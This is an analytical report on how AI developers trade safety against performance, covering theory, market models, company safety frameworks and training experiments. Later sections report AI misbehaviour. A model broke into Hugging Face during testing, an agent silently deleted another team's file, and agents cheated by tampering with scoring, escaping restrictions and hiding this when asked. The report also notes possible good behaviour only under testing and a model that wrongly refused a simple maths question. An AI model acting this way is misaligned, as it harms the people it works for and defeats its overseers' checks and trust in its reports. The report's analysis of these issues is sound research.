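Young expects some of the tax to disappear as models get larger. A model typically represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so even unrelated concepts have to overlap slightly. Larger models have more dimensions, which leaves more room to separate them. If the concepts' directions are random, m unrelated capabilities add about m/d to the tax rate on average, where d is the number of dimensions.

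The other part comes from the tasks themselves, so a larger model would not remove it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what a reader believes and anticipating objections. Advanced chemistry may also overlap with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds.

For example, suppose the lasting part of the tax rate is 0.25 and the company also wants to preserve 100 unrelated capabilities. With 1,000 dimensions, the tax rate is about 0.35 and the tax-free gain is 0.81B. With 10,000 dimensions, the tax rate is about 0.26 and the tax-free gain is 0.86B. As the number of dimensions grows, the tax-free gain approaches a limit of 0.87B. If the number of capabilities worth preserving grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the rest of the tax rate doesn't shrink either.

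Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes. A tax that keeps falling as models grow would be an engineering problem that larger models help to solve, while one that levels off would be a lasting trade-off. The tax could differ a lot between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that alignment training barely reduced performance on one task and severely reduced it on another. However, the lasting part of Young's tax also ignores whether a capability supports safety or conflicts with it. A capability that naturally supports safety would add to the supposedly irreducible tax, even though improving it would make the model safer.

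The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. Young notes that earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, because they would fit any theory in which the trade-off can range from full to none. The theory covers only small changes to a model and its average behaviour, so the tax for resisting deliberate attacks is probably higher. It also assumes that the safety direction has been correctly identified, but a developer could move a model a long way in a direction that turns out not to make the system safe.

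*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether models have a separate safety direction. The researchers looked for directions specific to safety in the weights and internal activity of five open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The directions most associated with alignment training strengthened whatever the model learned next, whether solving maths problems or giving harmful answers.

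In another test, they trained models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, then removed the part of the change from training that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. This suggests that measuring the angle could be much harder than the theory implies, though it is consistent with Young's formula, which allows for overlap. Young's assumption also has some support, including earlier work that found refusals depend on roughly one direction.

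### Whether competition can make safety profitable

Even if safety doesn't reduce performance, somebody has to pay for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models when the profit motive would lead companies to pay. In this setup, one provider sells several competing firms access to a language model. The firms could be travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. These accidents damage the agency's reputation or lead to fines.

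The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over fees. Each firm can pay for further training before deciding how much to produce. Tsoy assumes that more safety training does not make the model less useful, because the provider has already chosen a balance between safety and usefulness and more data only brings the model closer to it.

If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, a firm that does its own training will choose

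N = √(A·b/λ)

where N is the total amount of safety data behind its model, b is the accident cost per unit sold when N is 1, λ is the price of data, and A is the profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one. Competition affects safety through A. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. The firm counts this as a gain, but for the industry as a whole it is partly a transfer from one firm to another. Firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit.

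The table applies Tsoy's formulas to products that are partly interchangeable (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). It uses 100 for the amount that each of two competing firms chooses.

| Number of firms | Safety data each firm chooses | Best for total industry profit | Best for profits and consumers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 64 |

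In every row, competing firms choose more safety than would maximise industry profit. But the amount each firm chooses falls as the number of firms rises, because each one sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents. Competition thus raises safety compared with a cartel of the same firms, while adding more competitors can lower it. (The last column leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.)

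The provider can reverse this decline. Its safety training helps every customer at once, so its return on that training grows with the number of firms. With enough firms, the provider may do so much that they do none of their own, and adding more firms then makes the model safer. But the provider collects only part of the benefit through fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. While firms still add their own training, they make up the difference and the final level of safety stays the same, but they pay separately for work the provider could have done once for everyone.

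The competition in this model is between firms that use AI, not between the companies that develop it. Tsoy briefly considers several providers and expects that, as long as customers find it hard to switch, only the fees would fall and the safety results would stay much the same. The analysis does not include a race between providers to build the most capable model. Tsoy also assumes that the firms that use AI are alike and that access to AI does not let one of them drive the others out of business.

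Some risk compensation is possible even here. Safer models lower the firms' costs, so the firms produce more and use the models more. If some accidents happen regardless of safety training, greater use causes more of them. Tsoy finds that counting harm to consumers can therefore either raise or lower the best level of safety investment.

### Safety that buyers cannot observe

Tsoy's model covers frequent, limited errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency, for example, can see whether its chatbot gives bad advice. Over 10,000 conversations, a chatbot that gives bad advice in 1% of them will do so about 100 times, and one that gives it in 0.1% will do so about 10 times. Customers complain about bad advice, so the agency has a good reason to pay more for the safer chatbot.

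Buyers can learn almost nothing about the risk of a rare catastrophe from a system's track record. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The probability of three years without a catastrophe is 99.7% for the first and 99.97% for the second, so a clean record barely helps a buyer tell them apart. Even a buyer who knew which was safer might not pay much more for it, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

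The market may therefore set a minimum only for the kinds of safety that buyers notice. It could even draw money away from preventing catastrophes if a company has a fixed safety budget and spends more of it on visible problems. Outside pressure can have a similar effect. Shlegeris notes in his post for Redwood Research that how easily outsiders can understand and verify a measure may matter more than how much it reduces risk.

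This is less of a problem for techniques that outsiders can test. Shlegeris gives this as one reason he is interested in AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm. Evaluators can check whether a company's safeguards stop an AI that is trying to get past them, and he thinks this is more reliable than judging from outside whether the AI has good goals.

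## The view that developers follow rules and outside pressure

Employees, customers, outside assessors and governments all press AI companies to take safety measures, and the leading companies have also written rules for themselves. A fourth view is that these demands explain more of what developers do than how they weigh safety against performance. On this view, a safety technique that reduces performance less matters only if it changes what people demand or how a developer meets the demand.

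### Measures that satisfy other people

The trade-off model fits the two developers that Shlegeris describes in his post for Redwood Research, one that is rushed and one that concedes a fixed budget to worried staff. But he thinks the cases where the model fails are plausibly more important.

The trade-off explanation fails when a company tries to satisfy someone with a different idea of safety. Staff may criticise their employer without having thought much about the risks, and the company will then do whatever calms them at the lowest cost. Outside assessors must defend their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on points they can justify. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, prefer ones that officials can verify, and face lobbying from the companies.

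Suppose a company does not itself care about some danger, and adopts a safety measure only if the approval it gains is worth more than the performance it loses. The numbers below are invented and use the same units for approval and performance.

| Measure | Performance lost | Value of approval | Cut in risk | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 1% | 0.2% | 4 points | No |
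| Public filter on alarming questions | 3% | 5% | 1 point | Yes |

The monitor removes four times as much risk as the filter and reduces usefulness by only a third as much, but the company adopts only the filter. Halving the usefulness lost to the monitor would not change that decision. The company would use the monitor if a researcher found a way for outsiders to check it, and so raised the approval it earns to 2%. Lost usefulness still has some influence, because the company would also adopt a monitor that reduced usefulness by less than 0.2%. Shlegeris accepts that lost usefulness is an important predictor of what companies will agree to, but thinks it might be less than half of the explanation.

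He suggests two responses. One is to make companies keener to reduce risk, or at least to appear to be reducing it, and then steer that motivation towards measures that work. The other is to campaign for particular measures, ranked by how hard it would be to get a company to adopt them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this kind of pressure from the inside. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few people do, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, and he gives no figures. But if he is right, the practices that spread this way will be those job candidates have heard of, which may not be those that reduce risk most.

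Closer access might help assessors see more than what a developer makes public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement in which four outside organisations examine the company's models and safeguards on site and talk to employees. These assessors could notice a good internal monitor that the public would never hear about, though they would still have to persuade others that it matters.

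### Rules that limit risk

A rule can also set a limit on risk and leave the developer to decide how to stay under it. Suppose a developer deploys the most capable system whose chance of causing a disaster is at most 10%. On the frontier s = 1 − p²/T, where T is again the state of safety technology, the risk is p²/T. The developer therefore chooses

p = √(0.1·T)

until it reaches the performance ceiling of 1. If a new technique raises T from 1 to 4, performance doubles from 0.32 to 0.63 and safety stays at 0.90. Income and substitution effects play no part in this, because the rule fixes the level of safety. Safety rises only when T passes 10 and the developer has no more performance to gain.

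Under such a rule, the frontier's curvature affects performance but not safety. On frontiers of the form s = 1 − p^n/T, cutting the risk at each level of performance by three quarters multiplies the permitted performance by 4^(1/n), as long as the developer stays below the ceiling. That is a factor of 16 when n is 0.5, 2 when n is 2 and 1.4 when n is 4.

Shlegeris points out that a legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would lead companies to look for ways to stay under it with the least loss of usefulness. But he doubts governments will set one. He expects companies to impose a takeover risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that agreed with him would do something far more drastic than argue over the figure. If a law did require companies to show that their risk was below a limit, he would almost certainly distrust the risk assessment rather than object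 to the limit.

Overrating a technique is also dangerous under a risk limit. If a company believes a technique has cut the risk by three quarters when it has only cut the risk by half, the company raises performance to 0.63, and the true risk doubles from 10% to 20%.

### Rules that require particular safeguards

Other rules require a specific safeguard, such as a monitor on every AI agent, regardless of its effect on overall risk. If engineers improve the monitor, a system that already uses it becomes safer, and the rule allows the developer no more performance than before.

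The table compares the 10% limit with a rule that requires the best available monitor. T now measures how good that monitor is. As before, the reckless developer always goes to the performance ceiling.

| T | Safety under a 10% risk limit | Safety with required monitor, reckless developer | Safety with required monitor, payoff s·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
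| 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each improvement in monitors makes the reckless developer safer, but it remains less safe than it would be under the limit until T reaches 10. The developer with payoff s·p uses the first improvements to raise performance, because the rule doesn't prevent this. Under a safeguard rule, better safeguards therefore lead to safer systems only when something else holds performance back, such as a technical ceiling, a legal cap or the time needed to build a more capable system.

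Safeguard rules can also require the wrong safeguard. A company that has to run a certain filter gains little from inventing a better one, and it must keep paying for the filter even if attackers learn to get past it.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires a form of monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs in the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Public embarrassment may explain why the company accepted the expense. But OpenAI also learned from the incident that the risk was larger than it had thought, and a developer that weighs safety against performance would respond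 to that too.

### What the companies' frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published policies for severe risks. It describes the policies as ways to keep risk at an acceptable level, which resembles a risk limit. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all combine limits with specific safeguards and some attention to cost.

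| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely (a recommendation for the whole industry) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk must be at an "acceptable level" |
| Named safeguards | Filters at least as robust as its first ones, access controls, rewards for finding flaws | Illustrative examples, not a checklist | Recommended security levels, or another level it judges adequate |
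| Attention to cost | Regular reports explain whether benefits justify the risks | Safety advisers try to recommend the least disruptive measures that work | Safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation" |

None of the three limits is a number. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give an acceptable probability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the sections on safeguards generally omit how much assurance they must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google DeepMind for still relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A company that decides for itself how much risk is acceptable can accept a little more when the performance is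 worth more, which is the same trade-off that a developer without a rule makes.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each new level of capability would require. For future systems, the company now finds such lists too rigid and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It still names safeguards for its present models and sets specific safety goals. One goal was to find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

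The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework applies to models with "Critical" capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. This rule caps performance, but better safety research can lift the cap. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal for the whole industry, with limits on capability that would change as confidence in safety improves. Part of the purpose of both rules is to let developers build more capable systems after a safety breakthrough.

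### Allowances for what rivals do

All three companies leave room to adjust to their competitors. When Google DeepMind judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, it reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 50%, the requirement to remain more protective would allow OpenAI to drop to 51%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the judgement about overall risk.

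Rivals' behaviour can make Anthropic either stricter or more lenient. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed them, and to delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it for about the same effort or less, Anthropic promises to try hard to match it but not necessarily to delay. A safeguard can therefore create an obligation for Anthropic once it becomes easy enough to copy.

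Anthropic may also go ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are already dangerous. In that case it must publish a comparison with competitors, and if this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

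### Whether rules survive when their cost changes

The main reply to this view is that companies rewrite their rules, so a trade-off may still shape their choices over longer periods. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Many of the changes were minor and some made the policy stricter, but others reduced the burden on the company. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had recently missed the old deadline by three days. In February 2026 the company made a much larger change, giving up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did.

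OpenAI once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reports that safety experts disagreed about the framework that replaced this promise. The new framework included the rule about halting at Critical capabilities, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026, with its Astra model close to the threshold, the company paused some of its work and announced a rewrite of the framework.

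The earlier model shows how better safety technology could affect a company's willingness to keep a rule. Suppose a developer with payoff s·p has promised to keep risk below 10%. Compared with its preferred choice, the promise lowers its payoff by 0.10 when T is 1, by 0.14 when T is 2, by 0.18 when T is 4, and not at all when T is 10. A moderate improvement in safety technology makes the promise more tempting to break because the developer gives up more performance by keeping it, but a large enough improvement removes the loss.

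Other things equal, a promise to limit risk is more likely to last on a bowed-out frontier, because the developer gains less performance by raising the limit. If T is 1 and the developer relaxes its limit from 10% to 20%, the performance it can reach rises fourfold on the bowed-in frontier with n = 0.5, but only by a fifth on the sharply bowed-out frontier with n = 4.

The history of revisions does not prove that companies made them because of cost. Companies have also learned a great deal since 2023, when nobody could describe in detail the safeguards that today's systems would need. Some recent changes have raised costs, including OpenAI's compulsory monitoring and the higher security standard that Google DeepMind now applies to misuse risks. A better test would be whether companies loosen rules as the cost of following them rises and tighten them as it falls, but their published records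 of changes rarely give the cost.

A legal limit could hold chosen safety in place for longer than a voluntary one, because laws are harder for a company to rewrite. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, and Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators with access to companies. Companies would still have a reason to lobby for looser legal limits whenever the existing ones kept them from a large gain in performance.

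## What measurements say about the frontier's shape

Estimating a frontier's curvature requires measuring at least three systems, whereas two are enough to estimate its slope. Ideally, the systems would come from one developer with fixed resources and differ only in how much performance the developer gave up for safety. In most experiments, researchers instead train one model using several methods, score each version on harmful requests and ordinary tasks, and report which method did best. These results provide a good deal of evidence about slopes and flat stretches, but less about curvature.

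### Averaging a model before and after training

In an early experiment, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) traced curves of performance against reward. For *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, they trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The reward covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, but on common-sense questions it first got better and then worse.

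The researchers then averaged the model's weights from before and after this training. Varying the averaging ratio from 0 to 1 gives a series of models between the two, which form a trade-off curve without further training. This curve was better than those of nearly all the alternatives, including stopping training early and penalising large changes to the weights.

Using separate ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers worked better still. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger open model, this method raised the share of its answers preferred to GPT-4's from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The released model was therefore inside the frontier, at least on these tests.

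Because the reward includes helpfulness, these curves only loosely represent the trade-off between safety and performance. They may also fall short of the true frontier. In the geometric theory described earlier, Young treats averaging as a straight line inside a curved frontier.

### Safety training and lost reasoning ability

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to refuse harmful questions, each with two alternative sets of 1,000 examples. The model reasons at length before refusing in the SafeChain examples, but refuses after a short, fixed thought in the DirectRefusal examples.

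The table shows results for one model, s1.1-32B. Accuracy is the model's average over three maths and science tests, and safety is the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave no harmful answer.

| Safety training | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 99.2% |
| SafeChain | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| None | 63.4% | 39.6% |

Moving from DirectRefusal to SafeChain loses 1.3 points of safety for each point of accuracy gained, and moving from SafeChain to no safety training loses 4.2. The frontier through the three versions therefore bows outward, and the SafeChain version is about 16 points safer than it would be on a straight line between the other two. With 1,000 questions, chance could explain only a few points of that gap.

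However, the two datasets teach different ways of refusing, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding more of the same safety training. SafeChain may simply be the better dataset for this model. A second model, DeepSeek32B, shows a similar bend, but the third, LIMO32B, does not. After SafeChain training, LIMO32B's accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 8 points lower, and it gave harmful answers slightly more often (30.5%, up from 29.5%).

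SafeChain training lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy on the same science questions by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. But its safety also improved less, by 8.6 points compared with 29.6 for s1.1-32B.

Later work has tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains on safety examples of moderate difficulty and defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training. This measures the tax at only one level of safety, so it doesn't show how fast the tax would grow if the developer wanted more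 safety.

### Training that protects other abilities

Some newer methods try to change how a model handles harmful requests without changing how it handles anything else. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first recorded the internal signals that 1,000 ordinary maths, coding and general-knowledge examples produce in a model. Each layer multiplies such signals by a matrix of weights. The researchers then allowed only changes to the weights that leave the result of this multiplication almost the same for the recorded signals. (Mathematicians call the set of such changes a null space.)

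They tried the method on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers on a standard test fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while the score on a set of maths problems went from 74.8% to 75.1%. An older method, W-DOOR, reached the same 0.5% but cut the maths score to 37.2%. A researcher who had only W-DOOR would have concluded that this much safety requires giving up half the model's mathematical ability. (W-DOOR was somewhat safer on a different test, so the comparison is not entirely one-sided.)

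This looks like a flat stretch of the frontier, but it ends. Niu and colleagues used ordinary examples to protect the model's abilities. When they raised the number of examples from 500 to 2,000, general performance improved but safety fell. Protecting more abilities leaves fewer directions in which safety training can change the model.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead correct each step of training. They estimate which changes to the model would harm helpfulness or truthfulness, and remove that part from every safety update. The harmful changes differ as the model trains, so they have to repeat the estimate every few steps. The table shows how the frequency of these estimates affected Qwen2.5-7B's safety, measured by a test of refusing harmful requests, and its performance, measured by a test of following instructions.

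| New estimate | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 63.4 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 61.9 |
| Never | 65.1 | 60.8 |

Going from two steps to five raises performance by 3.5 points and lowers safety by 8. But ten steps is worse than five on both measures, so these four settings do not all lie on a frontier. In another of the experiments, the method lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so it replaced part of the tax on performance with longer development. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data, a common alternative, took over four hours.

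*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of curvature. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that pick out which earlier words matter for the next one. The researchers scored each head by how strongly safety training conflicted with general ability in that head, then trained only the heads with the least conflict. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with general ability averaged over four tests and safety over three.

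| Heads trained for safety | General ability | Safety | Safety lost per point of ability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% with least conflict | 56.0 | 95.1 | |
| 25% with least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 0.5 |
| The same 25%, with conflicting updates corrected | 64.8 | 89.7 | 0.9 |
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 17 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Starting from no safety training, gaining the first 22 points of safety lowers general ability by 1.3 points, while gaining the next 5 lowers it by about 9. A developer willing to give up a fixed number of safety points for each point of ability would choose the third row whether that number was 1 or 16. Near such a sharp bend, moderate pressure toward either safety or ability would change the developer's choice little.

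The table leaves out the usual procedure, which is to train every head. That gave a general ability of 36.8 and a safety of 90.6, both worse than training only the best quarter. The fully trained model often skipped its reasoning on maths problems, and it refused to work out how much a babysitter earning $12 an hour makes in 50 minutes. Much of the loss in general ability came from a fault in the training and wasn't necessary for safety.

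Two other models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, also show an outward bend between training every head, the best quarter and none. For Mistral, one version of the training raised both scores, general ability from 35.5 to 38.6 and safety from 50.1 to 58.9. But the rows in the table are the best of many variants, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the curve look slightly better than it is.

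| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Averaging ratio | Full curves |
| Huang and colleagues | Training examples | Three points per model |
| Niu and colleagues | Training method, amount of protected data | Separate points and short curves |
| Sun and colleagues | Training method, frequency of estimates | Separate points and four settings of one dial |
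| Cai and colleagues | Number and choice of heads | Separate points and a short curve |

### Filters that became cheaper and more accurate

Developers can also put safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate AI models that check conversations for help with dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude models refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

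*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that resists misuse better, uses less computing power and refuses less. It refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 requests in a million, down from 3,800. A light check reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a heavier one. Suppose the light check adds 1% to the computing power used, and the heavier one would add 50% if it read everything. If the light check passes on 4% of the traffic, the heavier one adds only 2%, for a total of 3%.

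The new system uses 40 times less compute than a simpler baseline design. That baseline is not the 2025 system, so dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead by 40 would not give the new overhead. Still, safety, refusals and compute use all improved, so the frontier moved outward. The main change was that less performance was lost to safety. In the earlier examples, this kind of shift gave developers a reason to choose more safety, while a proportional cut in risk did not.

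Refusal rates vary widely between users, which the average doesn't show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test but 26% of those in a graduate-level one. That filter would hardly have affected someone writing emails but would often have blocked a research chemist. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping just as much misuse.

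### How uneven risk bends the frontier outward

Suppose a very safe AI system costs ten times as much to run as an ordinary one. Using it for every task adds 900% to costs, which few companies would accept. Using it only for the riskiest 1% of tasks adds 9%. How much this improves safety depends on how much of the risk comes from those tasks.

In the next table, the riskiest 1% of tasks carry 70% of the total risk, the next 9% carry 20%, and the remaining 90% carry 10%. These shares are invented. The safe system removes all the risk from the tasks it handles.

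| Tasks given to the safe system | Added cost | Risk removed, riskiest tasks first | Risk removed, tasks chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 70% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 900% | 100% | 100% |

When the company chooses tasks at random, each percentage point of added cost removes the same amount of risk, so the frontier is a straight line. When it starts with the riskiest tasks, the first 9 percentage points of added cost remove an average of 7.8 points of risk each, and the last 810 remove about 0.01 each. If performance is measured as the money saved by not using the safe system, the frontier then bows out sharply. The bend is sharper when risk is spread more unevenly across tasks.

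By randomly assigning requests to two systems, a company can reach any point on the straight line between them, so a frontier made of averages over many requests need not bow inward. For example, the model that became s1.1-32B had an accuracy of 40.8% and a safety of 83.3% before its reasoning training. A company could match that accuracy with an average safety of 88.8% by sending about a third of its requests to the SafeChain version and the rest to the DirectRefusal version. The average is misleading if users can repeat a request until they reach the less safe system. Mixing also doesn't help with a single decision, such as whether to release a model's weights.

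### Whether developers can identify risky tasks in advance

The 9% figure assumes that someone can tell which tasks are riskiest before an AI carries them out. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives some evidence from biology. Its researchers asked three Claude models to screen toxins and harmless biological sequences, and sometimes a model refused to engage with a sequence. The table treats each refusal as a flag that sends the task to the safe system. It also assumes that one task in 1,000 is dangerous and that all dangerous tasks are equally risky.

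| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Added cost | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 60% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 339% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Almost all of the added cost comes from harmless tasks because they far outnumber dangerous ones. At Opus 4.8's detection rates, about 86 harmless tasks would go to the safe system for every dangerous one. Missed tasks separately limit how much the risk can be reduced, because 24% of it stays with the ordinary system however carefully the flagged tasks are handled.

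These figures are probably too pessimistic for most work. The harmless sequences in the test look much more like toxins than ordinary requests do, and Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse only one in 2,000 real requests. *BioFirewall* also warns that a refusal does not show that the model recognised a danger. Some models may just be reluctant to discuss biology, and a purpose-built detector could do better.

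A harder problem is that some tasks look routine until something goes wrong. In one test, described below, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. A company that sorted tasks by their description would be unlikely to put this one in the riskiest 1%. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face.

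People who want to misuse an AI also have a reason to make their requests look harmless, and an AI with harmful goals of its own would have a reason to wait for a task with few safeguards. Limiting what most tasks can affect is more dependable than predicting which ones are risky. If an agent has no password for a company's live systems, its mistakes can do less damage there, whatever anyone predicted about the task. The company can then keep its most expensive safeguards for the few agents with access. This removes some of the guesswork from finding risky tasks, but it makes the agents without access less useful.

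### Whether more capable systems are less safe

In most recent comparisons, more capable models behave better. One might expect the opposite if developers could gain performance only by giving up safety. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The tracker's 25 scenarios include the storage task above.

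| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, yet they cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper and faster model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which anyone can download, were among those that cheated most.

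The UK's AI Security Institute found less difference between models in July 2026. It gave five of them cybersecurity puzzles with clear rules and counted attempts to get around them by searching for published answers, attacking the wrong systems or escaping network restrictions. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The rates for Anthropic's models were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

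Even models from the same developer can behave very differently. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. But all these rates come from tests, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use.

A low cheating rate is a measure of both performance and safety, because an agent that fakes its results has not done the job. Customers are likely to notice, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce cheating that they may not have for dangers that mostly affect other people. Some evidence links cheating to those dangers. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the worry that such a model will do more harm where more is at stake, and InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

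Cheating may also be harder to catch in some models than in others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most models in the institute's tests would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either.

### Why different developers do not trace one frontier

A graph of all these models would not trace a single frontier, because each developer's frontier depends on its own techniques, data and computing power. Each model's position on the graph also depends on how much its developer cares about safety.

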